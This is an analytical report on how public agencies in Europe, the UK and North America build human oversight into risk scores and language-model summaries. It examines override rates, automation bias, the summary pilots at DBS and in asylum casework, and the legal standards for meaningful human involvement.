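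Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess, among other things, whether a prisoner is likely to commit a violent crime after release. The result can influence decisions on leave and parole. Saura and Aragó (2021) reported in the newspaper investigation *Un algoritmo impreciso condiciona la libertad de los presos* ("An imprecise algorithm affects prisoners' freedom") that staff had departed from the tool's result in only 3.2% of cases.

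Neither figure proves rubber-stamping, since careful staff would also rarely override a very accurate tool. But a low override rate does limit how many errors staff could be correcting. Suppose a tool gives the wrong level in 20% of cases and staff override it in 3.2%. Even if every override is right, they correct only 16% of the errors. If the tool is wrong in only 4% of cases, the same override rate could mean that they correct 80% of the errors. Interpreting the override rate therefore requires an estimate of the tool's error rate, which neither figure includes.

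Spanish officers using the version of VioGén that Eticas studied could raise the software's level but not lower it. The 95% therefore includes some cases in which an officer thought the level was too high but had no way to record the disagreement.

Staff also supply many of the answers that both tools use to calculate their results. An official who thinks the result is wrong may be able to change an answer instead of overriding the level, and the log will then show agreement. It is equally possible that the official agrees with the result because their own judgement already informed the answers. Logging changes made to the answers after the first result appears would help to distinguish these cases.

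A risk level that is too low can have terrible consequences. The New York Times article *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024) describes a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom it had rated as at negligible or low risk. The low ratings missed many of the women who most needed protection, and officers' ability to raise the level either failed as a safeguard or went unused. The review can't show how often officers should have overridden the tool, because it leaves out the women with low ratings who came to no further harm.

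Effort alone does not explain override rates. Allegheny's call screeners closed about a third of the cases labelled "mandatory", although doing so required a supervisor's approval, which is more work than ticking a box and writing a sentence. Extra work deters people less when they have strong reasons of their own to reject the advice.

### Inspectors who ignored a better ranking

High override rates are not necessarily reassuring, even if low ones are worrying. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) studied a pilot in a city department that inspects restaurants. The department tried two algorithms, one simple and one more sophisticated, for ranking restaurants by their likely violations. Both predicted violations considerably better than the department's existing approach.

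Decisions did not improve, because inspectors were allowed to depart from the ranking and did. They did so partly to pursue the department's other aims, and the results were no better. For example, an inspector might visit three restaurants on one street instead of the riskiest one across town. That can be a sensible use of time, but it doesn't use the prediction to find violations.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 departments. Some had tried using data to set priorities, and all of them left inspectors considerable authority over where to go. A manager who wants a ranking to influence that choice therefore has to decide which reasons for overriding it are acceptable. Making every override laborious would deter justified overrides as well as unjustified ones. It may be better to include travel time and overdue visits in the ranking, so that inspectors have less need to override it.

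### Relying on advice while someone watches

When an agency logs every override, others can see when staff reject the tool's advice. The usual worry is that staff will follow the tool to avoid blame, as McLaughlin and Spiess predict for officials who expect to be blamed for departing from it. But Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that being observed can make people less likely to follow a tool's advice.

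Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, for a 30-minute job categorising images. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then switch. The job paid $10. Ratings from a human resources specialist would help determine the best 30% of workers, who would be offered a second session at double the pay. For a random group of workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had changed an answer after seeing the recommendation. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge them on expected accuracy in the same task.

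Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, and both differences were significant at the 1% level. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also followed good advice less often and didn't become better at choosing when to switch.

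The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they could choose whether public feedback on their profile would emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show their use of AI. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their strong record did not restore their reliance on the AI.

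The fear was also justified. When Almog rehired some workers and had them rate others, they gave people lower ratings for following the AI, even though their own pay depended only on picking someone accurate. Following three more recommendations lowered a person's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did.

The participants were freelancers doing a short job for a stranger, and an employer can check whether images are categorised correctly. A benefit office differs in both respects. Almog argues that the effect is probably larger in ordinary workplaces, where it is less clear what an evaluator is looking for. That seems likely for public agencies, where a supervisor often has no measure of accuracy and may judge staff by the override rate because it is the only number available. But caseworkers who know their supervisor well may worry less about their override rate.

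Override logs can push staff toward or away from the tool's advice, depending on what they think the log's reader will disapprove of. A supervisor who questions only overrides encourages agreement, but one who thinks 98% agreement looks lazy gives staff a reason to disagree now and then, perhaps in cases where the tool was right. IPIC's managers can see counts of accepted and rejected recommendations, so either pressure is possible there, even without targets. In both cases the log is no longer a neutral record, because staff make some of the recorded choices to avoid the reader's disapproval.

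An agency still needs the log, but it can limit the damage by keeping case details for review and leaving individual override rates off the manager's dashboard. It can also tell staff who reads the log and why. Almog's experiment suggests that reassurance may not be enough, because the workers knew the evaluator had been told to care only about accuracy and reacted anyway. Leaving the rates off the dashboard is more reliable, but it makes it harder for a manager to notice a caseworker who accepts every recommendation.

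### Making both choices equally easy

Asking officials for a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation would fix an uneven screen. In the earlier calculation, adding the penalty of 4 to both choices cancels it out, and the caseworker again rejects whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. But the time adds up. Suppose a team receives 100 recommendations, accepts 80 and rejects 20, and that each written reason takes two minutes and each supervisor review takes ten.

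| Design | Staff time on reasons | Supervisor's time on review |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for rejecting only | 40 minutes | None |
| Reasons for both choices | 200 minutes | None |
| Reasons for a random tenth of all decisions | 20 minutes | None |
| No reasons, supervisor reviews a random tenth | None | 100 minutes |

Requiring caseworkers to give reasons whether they accept or reject the advice takes five times as long as requiring reasons only when they reject it, and most of the extra time goes on cases where nothing is wrong. Staff with forty cases to clear would soon paste in a standard sentence. A shorter question, such as which fact in the file best supports the decision, might produce more thought for less work.

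If the system requests an explanation at random for one decision in ten, and an explanation takes two minutes, then accepting and rejecting the advice each add an average of 12 seconds. The request has to appear after the official has decided, and with equal probability for both choices, or officials will learn to avoid it. However, the agency then collects only a tenth of the explanations for rejections, which are the ones most likely to reveal a faulty rule. It could keep an optional comment box for rejections, or ask for reasons more often when a rule is new and less often once it has proved reliable.

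Sampled review has the advantage of checking the decision itself, not just the official's account of it. It works best if the reviewer reads the file before seeing the recommendation or the first decision, because the reviewer may otherwise anchor on them. The sample has to include accepted recommendations, since those contain the errors that staff missed.

The Home Office says it checks a random sample of data from each IPIC feature or rule once a year. This might find a faulty rule, but it does not test whether caseworkers were right to accept the rule's output, and a faulty rule could run for as long as a year before the next check.

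How much reviewers can learn from a sample depends more on the number of cases in it than on its share of the total. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticises the Home Office because experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries that another of its tools produced between April and July. For a tool with 5,000 outputs, 0.3% is 15 cases. If 5% of the outputs contain a serious mistake, there is a 46% chance that 15 random cases will include no serious mistakes (0.95^15). With 100 cases, the chance is less than 1%. For a tool with a million outputs, 0.3% would be 3,000 cases, which is plenty to estimate an overall error rate, though perhaps not to find a rule that causes mistakes only for a small group.

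## What changes when the tool writes a summary instead of giving a score?

A large language model wrote the Home Office summaries that experts sampled. Such a model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and writes new text in response to an instruction. Public bodies use these models to condense case files, draft letters and assessments, and answer staff questions about policy.

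An official can ignore a score and judge the case from the file. A summary is harder to set aside because it covers the same material as the file and takes far less time to read. In Allegheny County, screeners coped with faulty scores partly because they could look up each family's history separately, but an official who has read only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

Suppose a care home reports a worker for rough handling and sends 60 pages of evidence. A one-page summary could go wrong in several ways:

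| Fault | Summary | Evidence | How the official could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Police charged him in 2023" | The police took no action | Open the cited document |
| Distortion | "He admitted pushing a resident" | He admitted pushing past a resident | Read the original sentence |
| Omission | Nothing about earlier jobs | A letter on page 41 shows that another home dismissed him for hurting a resident | Read page 41 |

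An official who opens the citations can find the invention and the distortion but not the omission, because the summary has no sentence about the dismissal and so no citation for it.

### Summaries of barring referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the UK's lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Its guidance asks employers to refer anyone they believe has harmed, or may harm, a vulnerable person. In October 2026 DBS published a transparency record for a tool that summarises these referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record and criticises the design.

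Caseworkers use the tool at triage, when they first look at a case. As soon as a caseworker opens a referral from the online portal, the software attaches a PDF of key points, each citing a document in the file, so the summary is available before the caseworker has read any evidence. The triage team of about 16 people receives around 1,200 cases a month, or three or four per person each working day.

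The software uses one model to describe images, another to search the documents and a third to write the text. Automated checks then test whether the text follows from the passages the search found. Illingworth points out that a summary could pass these checks, with every citation working, even if the search had missed a crucial page.

DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figure. Even if DBS found no serious faults in the 140 real cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, or around 25 cases a month.

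The record lists over-reliance as a risk. The stated safeguards are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Caseworkers still make every decision. Illingworth objects that DBS is just telling people to rely on the tool less. This is a little unfair, since quality assurance can involve a second person checking the work, but that person will find an omission only by reading the file as well as the summary.

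Some mistakes can be caught later. If DBS proposes to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can dispute a false statement. But a case never reaches this step if a caseworker closes it at triage because the summary left out the worst evidence.

### What the asylum pilots measured

More evidence is available on two tools for officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other, a chat-based search assistant, finds and summarises the department's information on conditions in claimants' countries. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, both tools create new text instead of just organising existing sources.

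Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff who had each tool with staff who didn't.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
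| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without each tool. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe. The evaluation doesn't report the sample size, staff recorded their own times, and the department chose the offices because they were available.

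The pilot couldn't show what officials do with a bad summary, because specialists had read every interview summary in advance and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries thought the tool had influenced their decisions, but they would find it hard to notice if a fact missing from a summary had affected a decision.

The summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some staff said they saved little time as a result. Of the 26 people who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

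Ministers say that the tool saves time, and a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* states that officials must still read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, sees a contradiction, because the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reviewing the transcript. In his view, the tool saves time only to the extent that staff read the summary instead of the record.

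He may be partly right. The 23 minutes were a 32% saving, so staff without the tool must have spent about 72 minutes on each transcript, and staff with it about 49. But people can read faster when they already know the outline of a story. An official returning to a case after several weeks might also use the summary instead of rereading a transcript they had already read carefully. The department could find out by logging which pages staff open and for how long.

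### Checks after the rollout

According to Open Rights Group, the policy search reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025 and the summaries followed in April 2026. Home Office specialists have since checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published figures don't explain the other 19. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged a second time, and 30 of them failed again. If all 56 came from the original sample, the specialists confirmed failures in about 15% of the 203 summaries.

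The pilot's 9% error rate and the 22% from later checks are not directly comparable, though Open Rights Group says the rate is higher than in the pilot. The pilot counted summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. The later checks used a marking form with five criteria, and a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. Illingworth notes that the form also scores relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make it fail. The 22% may still include some omissions, because a specialist might judge a summary with a serious gap to be useless, but nobody can tell how many.

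The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool has written, so Illingworth assumes one for each of about 17,500 cases a month and gets the same 0.3% checking rate as Open Rights Group. Open Rights Group says both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how a newer model would perform.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but they sent only seven reports in four months. If the failure rate was near 22%, staff either missed most of the faults or didn't report them. The department regularly checks whether officials considered all the evidence, but these quality checks don't cover the summaries.

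Asylum seekers would be most likely to notice an omission in the summary. They can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary, and nobody specifically tells them that AI was used. Letting them read and correct the summary would be a simple check, although it would take time and might require translation.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office told WIRED that its asylum tools only help staff navigate interview records and policy information, and that it has committed to publishing updated evaluations. A year earlier, the borders inspectorate had found that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

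### Will people open the sources?

Adding references to a summary helps only if people look at them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 208 online participants who used a language model to check facts. Each participant judged eight claims. The screen showed the model's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. All participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

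Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. This overstates the difference, because the second figure includes people whose "explanation" only repeated the verdict and the certainty. Among those who saw an explanation of the verdict, the figures were 71% for the evidence and 61% for the explanation. Among those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty, they were 65% and 59%, a difference that was not significant.

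About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside pages only 10% to 28% of the time. The difference is probably partly because participants could read the evidence without leaving the screen. Fact-checking may also have seemed more serious than the tasks in some of the earlier studies. This suggests that citations in a caseworker's tool should open the relevant passage beside the summary instead of a separate 60-page document.

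Generated text also reduced how much people read. Of the participants without a real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. The documents were short and participants had nothing else to do, so a caseworker with a good summary of a long file may well open even less of the file.

The experiment doesn't show that evidence prevents over-reliance, because every participant could open the documents and there was no group without evidence for comparison. Participants used the model's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. People who trusted the system more also tended to use the evidence less, so links may do little to help the staff most inclined to accept a faulty summary.

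In early test sessions, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the model. When the researchers instead asked whether to use the model's verdict, participants paid more attention to the model. Only five people took part, but the sessions suggest that people might read more if the question on a form is "What does the evidence show?" rather than "Is this summary acceptable?"

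The researchers had also removed the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability instead. In a barring referral, an accusation from a rival colleague and a hospital record deserve different weight, so each citation should show the document's author and date.

### Answers that a supervisor approves

Citizens Advice, a charity that advises the public on problems such as debt and benefits, worked with a government AI team to develop an assistant called Caddy. While helping a client, an adviser sends Caddy a question. Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources such as GOV.UK, and a supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser sees it (SCVO, *Building Caddy*, 2025). According to the developers' page, *Introducing Caddy*, the answer includes references.

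UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that 80% of Caddy's answers in early trials were good enough to go to advisers unchanged. The average phone call fell from eight minutes to four during a trial lasting several months, according to Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025). Shorter calls are a benefit only if clients get equally good advice. The 80% figure measures the quality of the drafts, not how many faulty answers supervisors approved.

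Supervisor approval takes time. Stanford Law School reports that some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and that the team was exploring this option for experienced advisers. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers need correcting. If supervisors catch 15 of them, five faulty answers could reach clients. If advisers approve their own answers and catch only eight, 12 could reach clients.

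Advisers may be less able to catch errors because they often ask about things they don't know. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), a contractor's account of a trial at England's education department, says that such tools save no time on simple questions that staff can already answer, and that users need to recognise inaccurate answers. But the tools often save the most time on questions whose answers users are least able to judge. A knowledgeable supervisor, or a reference that the adviser has time to read, can make up for this.

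### Drafts that an adviser edits

Officials can check a text more easily when they were present for the events it describes. The Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, tested a tool that drafts letters confirming the advice a client has received. The charity's *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* describes two pilots that produced more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send, another 47% needed edits that took less than two to three minutes, and the remaining letters, up to 8%, needed more work.

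An adviser who discussed a client's rent arrears can notice if the letter omits them, but a DBS caseworker opening a new referral can't check a summary against memory. The success of the letters is therefore little evidence of how well summaries of unread files would work. Even for the letters, Money Advice Trust's *CoA AI presentation* (2026) concludes that the service will need some human oversight and that staff must keep reviewing the tool to prevent incorrect advice.

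If the software saves both the draft and the final letter, managers can see what advisers changed. But an unchanged draft, like a high agreement rate, doesn't show whether the adviser checked the tool's output.

### What child welfare staff wanted from a language model

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with practitioners at a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that some families stayed under its supervision longer than necessary. Its caseworkers write a service plan for each family, with goals such as a father learning to control his anger, and record later events in casenotes.

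The researchers used a language model to identify which casenotes contained information about a plan's goals, and labelled the same notes by hand to check the results. They ran the model locally because the notes were sensitive. They concluded that the tools could help staff find gaps in their work by flagging progress on the plan or departures from it. But the tools failed to detect developments that take social work training and judgement to recognise, which is where practitioners would have wanted support.

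A model can extract a clear fact from a case note, such as that a father attended six anger management sessions. But a caseworker might infer from small remarks in a dozen notes that his children are still afraid of him, although no single note says so. A summary could list the sessions but leave out those remarks, which would make it accurate but misleading.

Caseworkers may be open to summaries. Moon and colleagues cite research in which homelessness caseworkers saw value in tools that summarise casenotes, and other studies in which staff struggled to find the main issues in dense files.

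### Which design choices have been tested?

| Design choice | Evidence from these trials |
|---|---|
| Put source text on the same screen | Most people in the fact-checking experiment opened it, but every group had it |
| Quote the source instead of paraphrasing | None, only an argument for it |
| Mark missing information | None, only an argument for it |
| Let staff edit a draft | The letter pilots measured how much editing was needed |
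| Require a supervisor's approval | Caddy's trials used it but did not isolate its effect |
| Show the summary before or after the file | None for summaries |

Quotations protect against distortion because the official reads the original words. In the care home example, quoting "I pushed past her" would prevent the mistake about the worker's admission. But someone still has to choose the quotations, and Warren and colleagues warn that evidence taken out of context can be highly persuasive. Quotations also make a summary longer, so it might help to paraphrase routine facts and quote only allegations, admissions and medical findings.

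Information can be missing from a summary because the file lacks a document or because the summary left it out. To flag missing documents, the software could compare the file with a checklist and display "No statement from the worker". To help staff find omissions, it could list the pages that the summary doesn't cite. A caseworker who saw "Pages 38 to 44 not cited" might look there and find a letter about an earlier dismissal. However, staff might treat every cited page as fully covered, even if the summary used only one line of it.

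Showing the summary first can help an official navigate a long file, but it may also influence how they read the evidence. Showing it afterwards lets them read the file independently but loses most of the time saved. Experiments with other kinds of advice found both benefits and drawbacks to making people decide before they see the advice, but those experiments did not involve long files. A compromise would be to show the employer's own account of the incident before the summary.

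DBS could test these choices with closed cases. Senior staff would pick files with one decisive fact, remove that fact from half of the summaries, and count how many caseworkers still found it under each design. This would measure over-reliance directly without putting current referrals at risk.

Tests on live cases also need a record of when staff used the tool. In September 2026 a minister said that the Department for Work and Pensions holds no data on the percentage of child maintenance cases that staff handle with help from AI (UK Parliament's *Children* (2026)).

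## What do law and official guidance require of the screen?

In much of Europe, if a caseworker only clicks "accept" without weighing the evidence, data protection law treats the decision as the computer's and restricts it. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for the companies that supply high-risk tools and the agencies that use them. Neither law specifies a screen design, so designers have to work out what to build from the laws' general wording and regulators' guidance.

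### When does a score become a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For a public agency, the main exception is a law that authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. A tool that leaves the decision to an official falls outside the restriction only if the official takes a real part in it. European regulators have warned that nobody can avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement".

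In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the restriction on automated decisions to scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the company that produced the score could say it had made no decision, and the bank might be unable to explain the score.

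The court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much, and the rate at which staff agree with the score can't settle the question. To show that staff don't rely on it too heavily, an agency would need evidence of what else they read and how they decide when the score is wrong.

After the ruling, the Dutch minister responsible for tax asked the country's data protection authority whether software could still select tax returns and benefit applications for checking. The authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, answered in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) and restated its conditions in a letter to the tax office, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025). Without a special law, an agency may use such a tool only if a human makes a meaningful assessment before anything significant happens to a person. The agency must also check for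 discrimination, and people must be able to find out about the selection.

A routine check or a little extra effort for the taxpayer does not normally count as a significant effect. The authority takes a stricter view if the "risk" label stays on file, leads to more checks in later years or reaches other agencies. A designer can reduce the legal risk by making the label expire and not sharing it automatically.

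Some lawyers think this reading is too lenient. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of risk selection in Dutch public bodies, summarises an article by Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani, who argue that the case law better supports treating the selection itself as the decision whenever it significantly affects someone. On that view, a human who looks at the case afterwards is too late to take part in the decision.

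### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Agencies have more freedom to make such decisions, except when they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must also tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

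In the UK, a poor screen may therefore trigger these safeguards, though it doesn't automatically make a decision unlawful. An agency that wrongly believes its caseworkers are meaningfully involved will probably not have built the safeguards.

The Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives nobody an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A reject button would probably keep a decision from counting as automated even if no one ever pressed it, though a button alone is not enough for other public bodies.

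How much more is the subject of ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator. It says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
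- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. The ICO says that occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. An agency can still use sampled reviews to assess how well its caseworkers decide, but not as a substitute for their decisions. It should also record how the caseworker was involved in each decision, which requires logging more than the final click.

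The timing requirement is a problem for tools that act before anyone reviews the case. The ICO gives the example of software that freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud, where the freeze can itself be a significant decision. DWP's advances model also stops a payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. The guidance doesn't specify how long a pause must last to count as significant.

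Hiding the score from the caseworker, as DWP does, also makes the last two criteria harder to meet. A caseworker who doesn't know that a model picked the case can judge it independently but can't take the model's limits into account. The best defence of this design is that the caseworker makes a fresh decision from the evidence, so the model only selects cases for review. That defence is weaker if caseworkers know that most cases in their queue are suspect.

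None of this guidance is final. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described it as still a draft in August 2026. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice. Once the code exists, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter. Ministers can also make regulations that specify which kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

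### The Dutch guidance on colours, order and routine

The most detailed official advice on the screen comes from the Netherlands. The data protection authority consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final guidance on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The draft is a set of questions for designers, covering the official's judgement, the technology, the work process and the agency's responsibilities. It states that it is not a checklist.

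The draft warns that a red risk score can suggest that someone has committed fraud when they have not, and recommends a more neutral display. A bare score of 0.5 means little unless the official can see what it is based on and how it compares with other scores. Because people anchor on what they see first, a label such as "potential fraudster" at the top of a file will influence how they read the rest. Even a list sorted alphabetically by city can be unfair. If staff start at the top and run out of time, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face a further check than someone from Zoetermeer.

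Several suggestions aim to stop the work becoming routine. A tool could include control questions, leave some cases for staff to decide without it, or mix in randomly chosen people it did not select. It could also replace a general score with a specific concern, such as "risk of burglary". The authority concedes that changing the display may change the decision, so that people in similar positions are treated differently. Adding random cases avoids that problem, and DWP's advances model already includes them.

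Other parts of the draft concern the power to disagree. In one example, a manager gets an automatic email saying that an employee is underperforming and immediately sees that the alert belongs to somebody else, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the system. To prevent this, a designer has to build a way to correct the data as well as a way to reject the result.

The authority has begun to apply these ideas. It wrote to the tax office after an inventory of more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The office reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%. The authority told the office to find out whether the intervention was meaningful, and warned that time pressure or an unclear system can hinder staff so much that a decision still counts as solely automated. A confusing screen can therefore contribute to a breach of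 data protection law in the Netherlands.

Dutch agencies disagree about what these requirements mean for the display. One told the researchers in the study of public bodies that meaningful intervention includes how a system visualises its result, and admitted that it fell just short of this standard because staff got no explanation of what the system had done. Another hides both the score and whether a client was added at random, so that advisers meet the client without prejudice. Both agencies could cite the guidance, under which designers should help officials understand the tool but avoid anchoring them.

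### What the AI Act will add

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text. The table lists some of the article's main requirements with examples of what a designer could build to meet them. The Act does not prescribe these examples.

| The person overseeing the tool must be able to | A designer could build | The Act does not say |
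|---|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits | A note on the screen listing what the tool leaves out and how often it is wrong | How much understanding is enough |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training cases in which the tool gives wrong advice | Whether awareness has to change what people do |
| Interpret the output correctly | A percentage beside each rank, tested on real users | What share of users must read it correctly |
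| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A reject control that takes no more work than accepting | How much extra work is acceptable |
| Stop the system | A "stop" button and a manual process to fall back on | Who in the agency may press it |

The second demand, that staff be aware of automation bias, is the hardest to turn into a feature. A banner reading "Do not over-rely on this score" would make them aware of it in a sense, but they could soon learn to ignore the banner, as doctors do with familiar alerts. The third, that users be able to interpret the output, is easier to test. In Augsburg, most ward staff misread the uncertainty bands even though an explanation was one click away, so a supplier who only added an information button would have weak grounds for claiming to meet this demand.

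Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires agencies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Agencies must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an appeal that arrives a year later, and the Act doesn't clearly require the logs to include what the official saw.

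As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 of the Act do not yet bind agencies. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the parts of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26.

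Many public-sector tools may fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits and several uses in policing, migration and the courts, but its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Most agencies in the Dutch study said their selection tools were not part of AI systems and were often simple decision trees. The GDPR matters more for these tools because it applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

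### Rules for government's own tools

The United States and Canada regulate federal agencies' tools through instructions from the centre of government. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them. The National Law Review lists further duties, including training, safeguards for human intervention and a way for people to appeal. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, but they can grant waivers, which they must report publicly with a justification.

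For a designer, this means building a way to intervene and a route from the decision letter to an appeal. The memorandum lets agencies judge what kind of oversight suits each use. It doesn't bind state or county governments, so it doesn't apply to Allegheny County's screening tool. It would apply to the Veterans Health Administration's opioid dashboard if the dashboard counts as high-impact AI.

Unlike Article 22, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that help a federal official decide as well as those that replace the official, so a department can't avoid it by adding a human. Departments answer a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive also requires notice to the people affected, an explanation, a means of recourse and training for staff.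 It doesn't specify how long the human must spend on a decision or what they must see, so an official who only clicks to approve could meet its wording without serving its purpose.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires disclosure instead of a particular design. Central government departments must publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. In the template, they describe what information the tool gives the decision-maker, how people review its output, what training they get and how the public can appeal. DWP's and DBS's records contain much of what outsiders know about their screens. But the standard doesn't require a screenshot, override figures or user testing, and an agency can comply fully even if its design is bad.

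### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these rest on a mistake. He reviewed 41 policies from around the world, which typically let agencies use a controversial tool as long as a person oversees it. Green cites evidence that people are bad at telling a tool's right advice from its wrong advice, and that explanations and warnings don't reliably fix this. If so, this oversight doesn't provide the protection that was supposed to justify using the tool.

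He also thinks the rules do harm, because an agency can answer critics by pointing to the human in charge, even if the tool is too inaccurate or unjust to use. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who used it rather than on the managers who bought it or the company that built it. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, some respondents to the Dutch consultation similarly said that involving an official can make a system look more legitimate while making it less accountable.

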